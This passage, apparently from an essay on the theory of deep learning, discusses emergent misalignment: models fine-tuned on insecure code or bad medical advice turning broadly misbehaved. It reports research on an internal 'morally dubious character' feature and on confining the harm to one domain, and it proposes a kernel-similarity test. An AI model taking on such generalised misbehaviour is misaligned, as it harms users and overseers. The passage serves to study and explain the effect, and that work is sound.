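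Explanations came afterwards, from researchers who examined the internals of the fine-tuned models. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the harmful behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing anything else. For the same amount of change in the weights, learning to behave badly in general lowered the training loss more than learning to give bad advice only in medicine. This resembles the preference for small weights in earlier derivations, but the researchers measured it in trained models rather than deriving it, and the measurement doesn't explain why general bad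 behaviour lowers the loss more.

Under the three-level division, emergent misalignment belongs to psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics, so the failure to foresee it doesn't refute the programme. But it does show that the programme is still far from being able to help with this kind of safety problem.

The kernel theory at least suggests a calculation. If fine-tuning is nearly linear, as some evidence indicates, training on one example changes the answer to any other question in proportion to the similarity K between them. One could compute K between a piece of insecure code and a question about the future of humanity to see whether it is large, then add the sentence about a security class to the request and see whether the effect disappears. This would be a demanding test, because the code stays the same. But K depends on the model's weights before fine-tuning, so even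 a correct prediction would rest on measuring a trained network. To avoid that, someone would have to derive from the original training text why a model treats careless code and contempt for people as similar.
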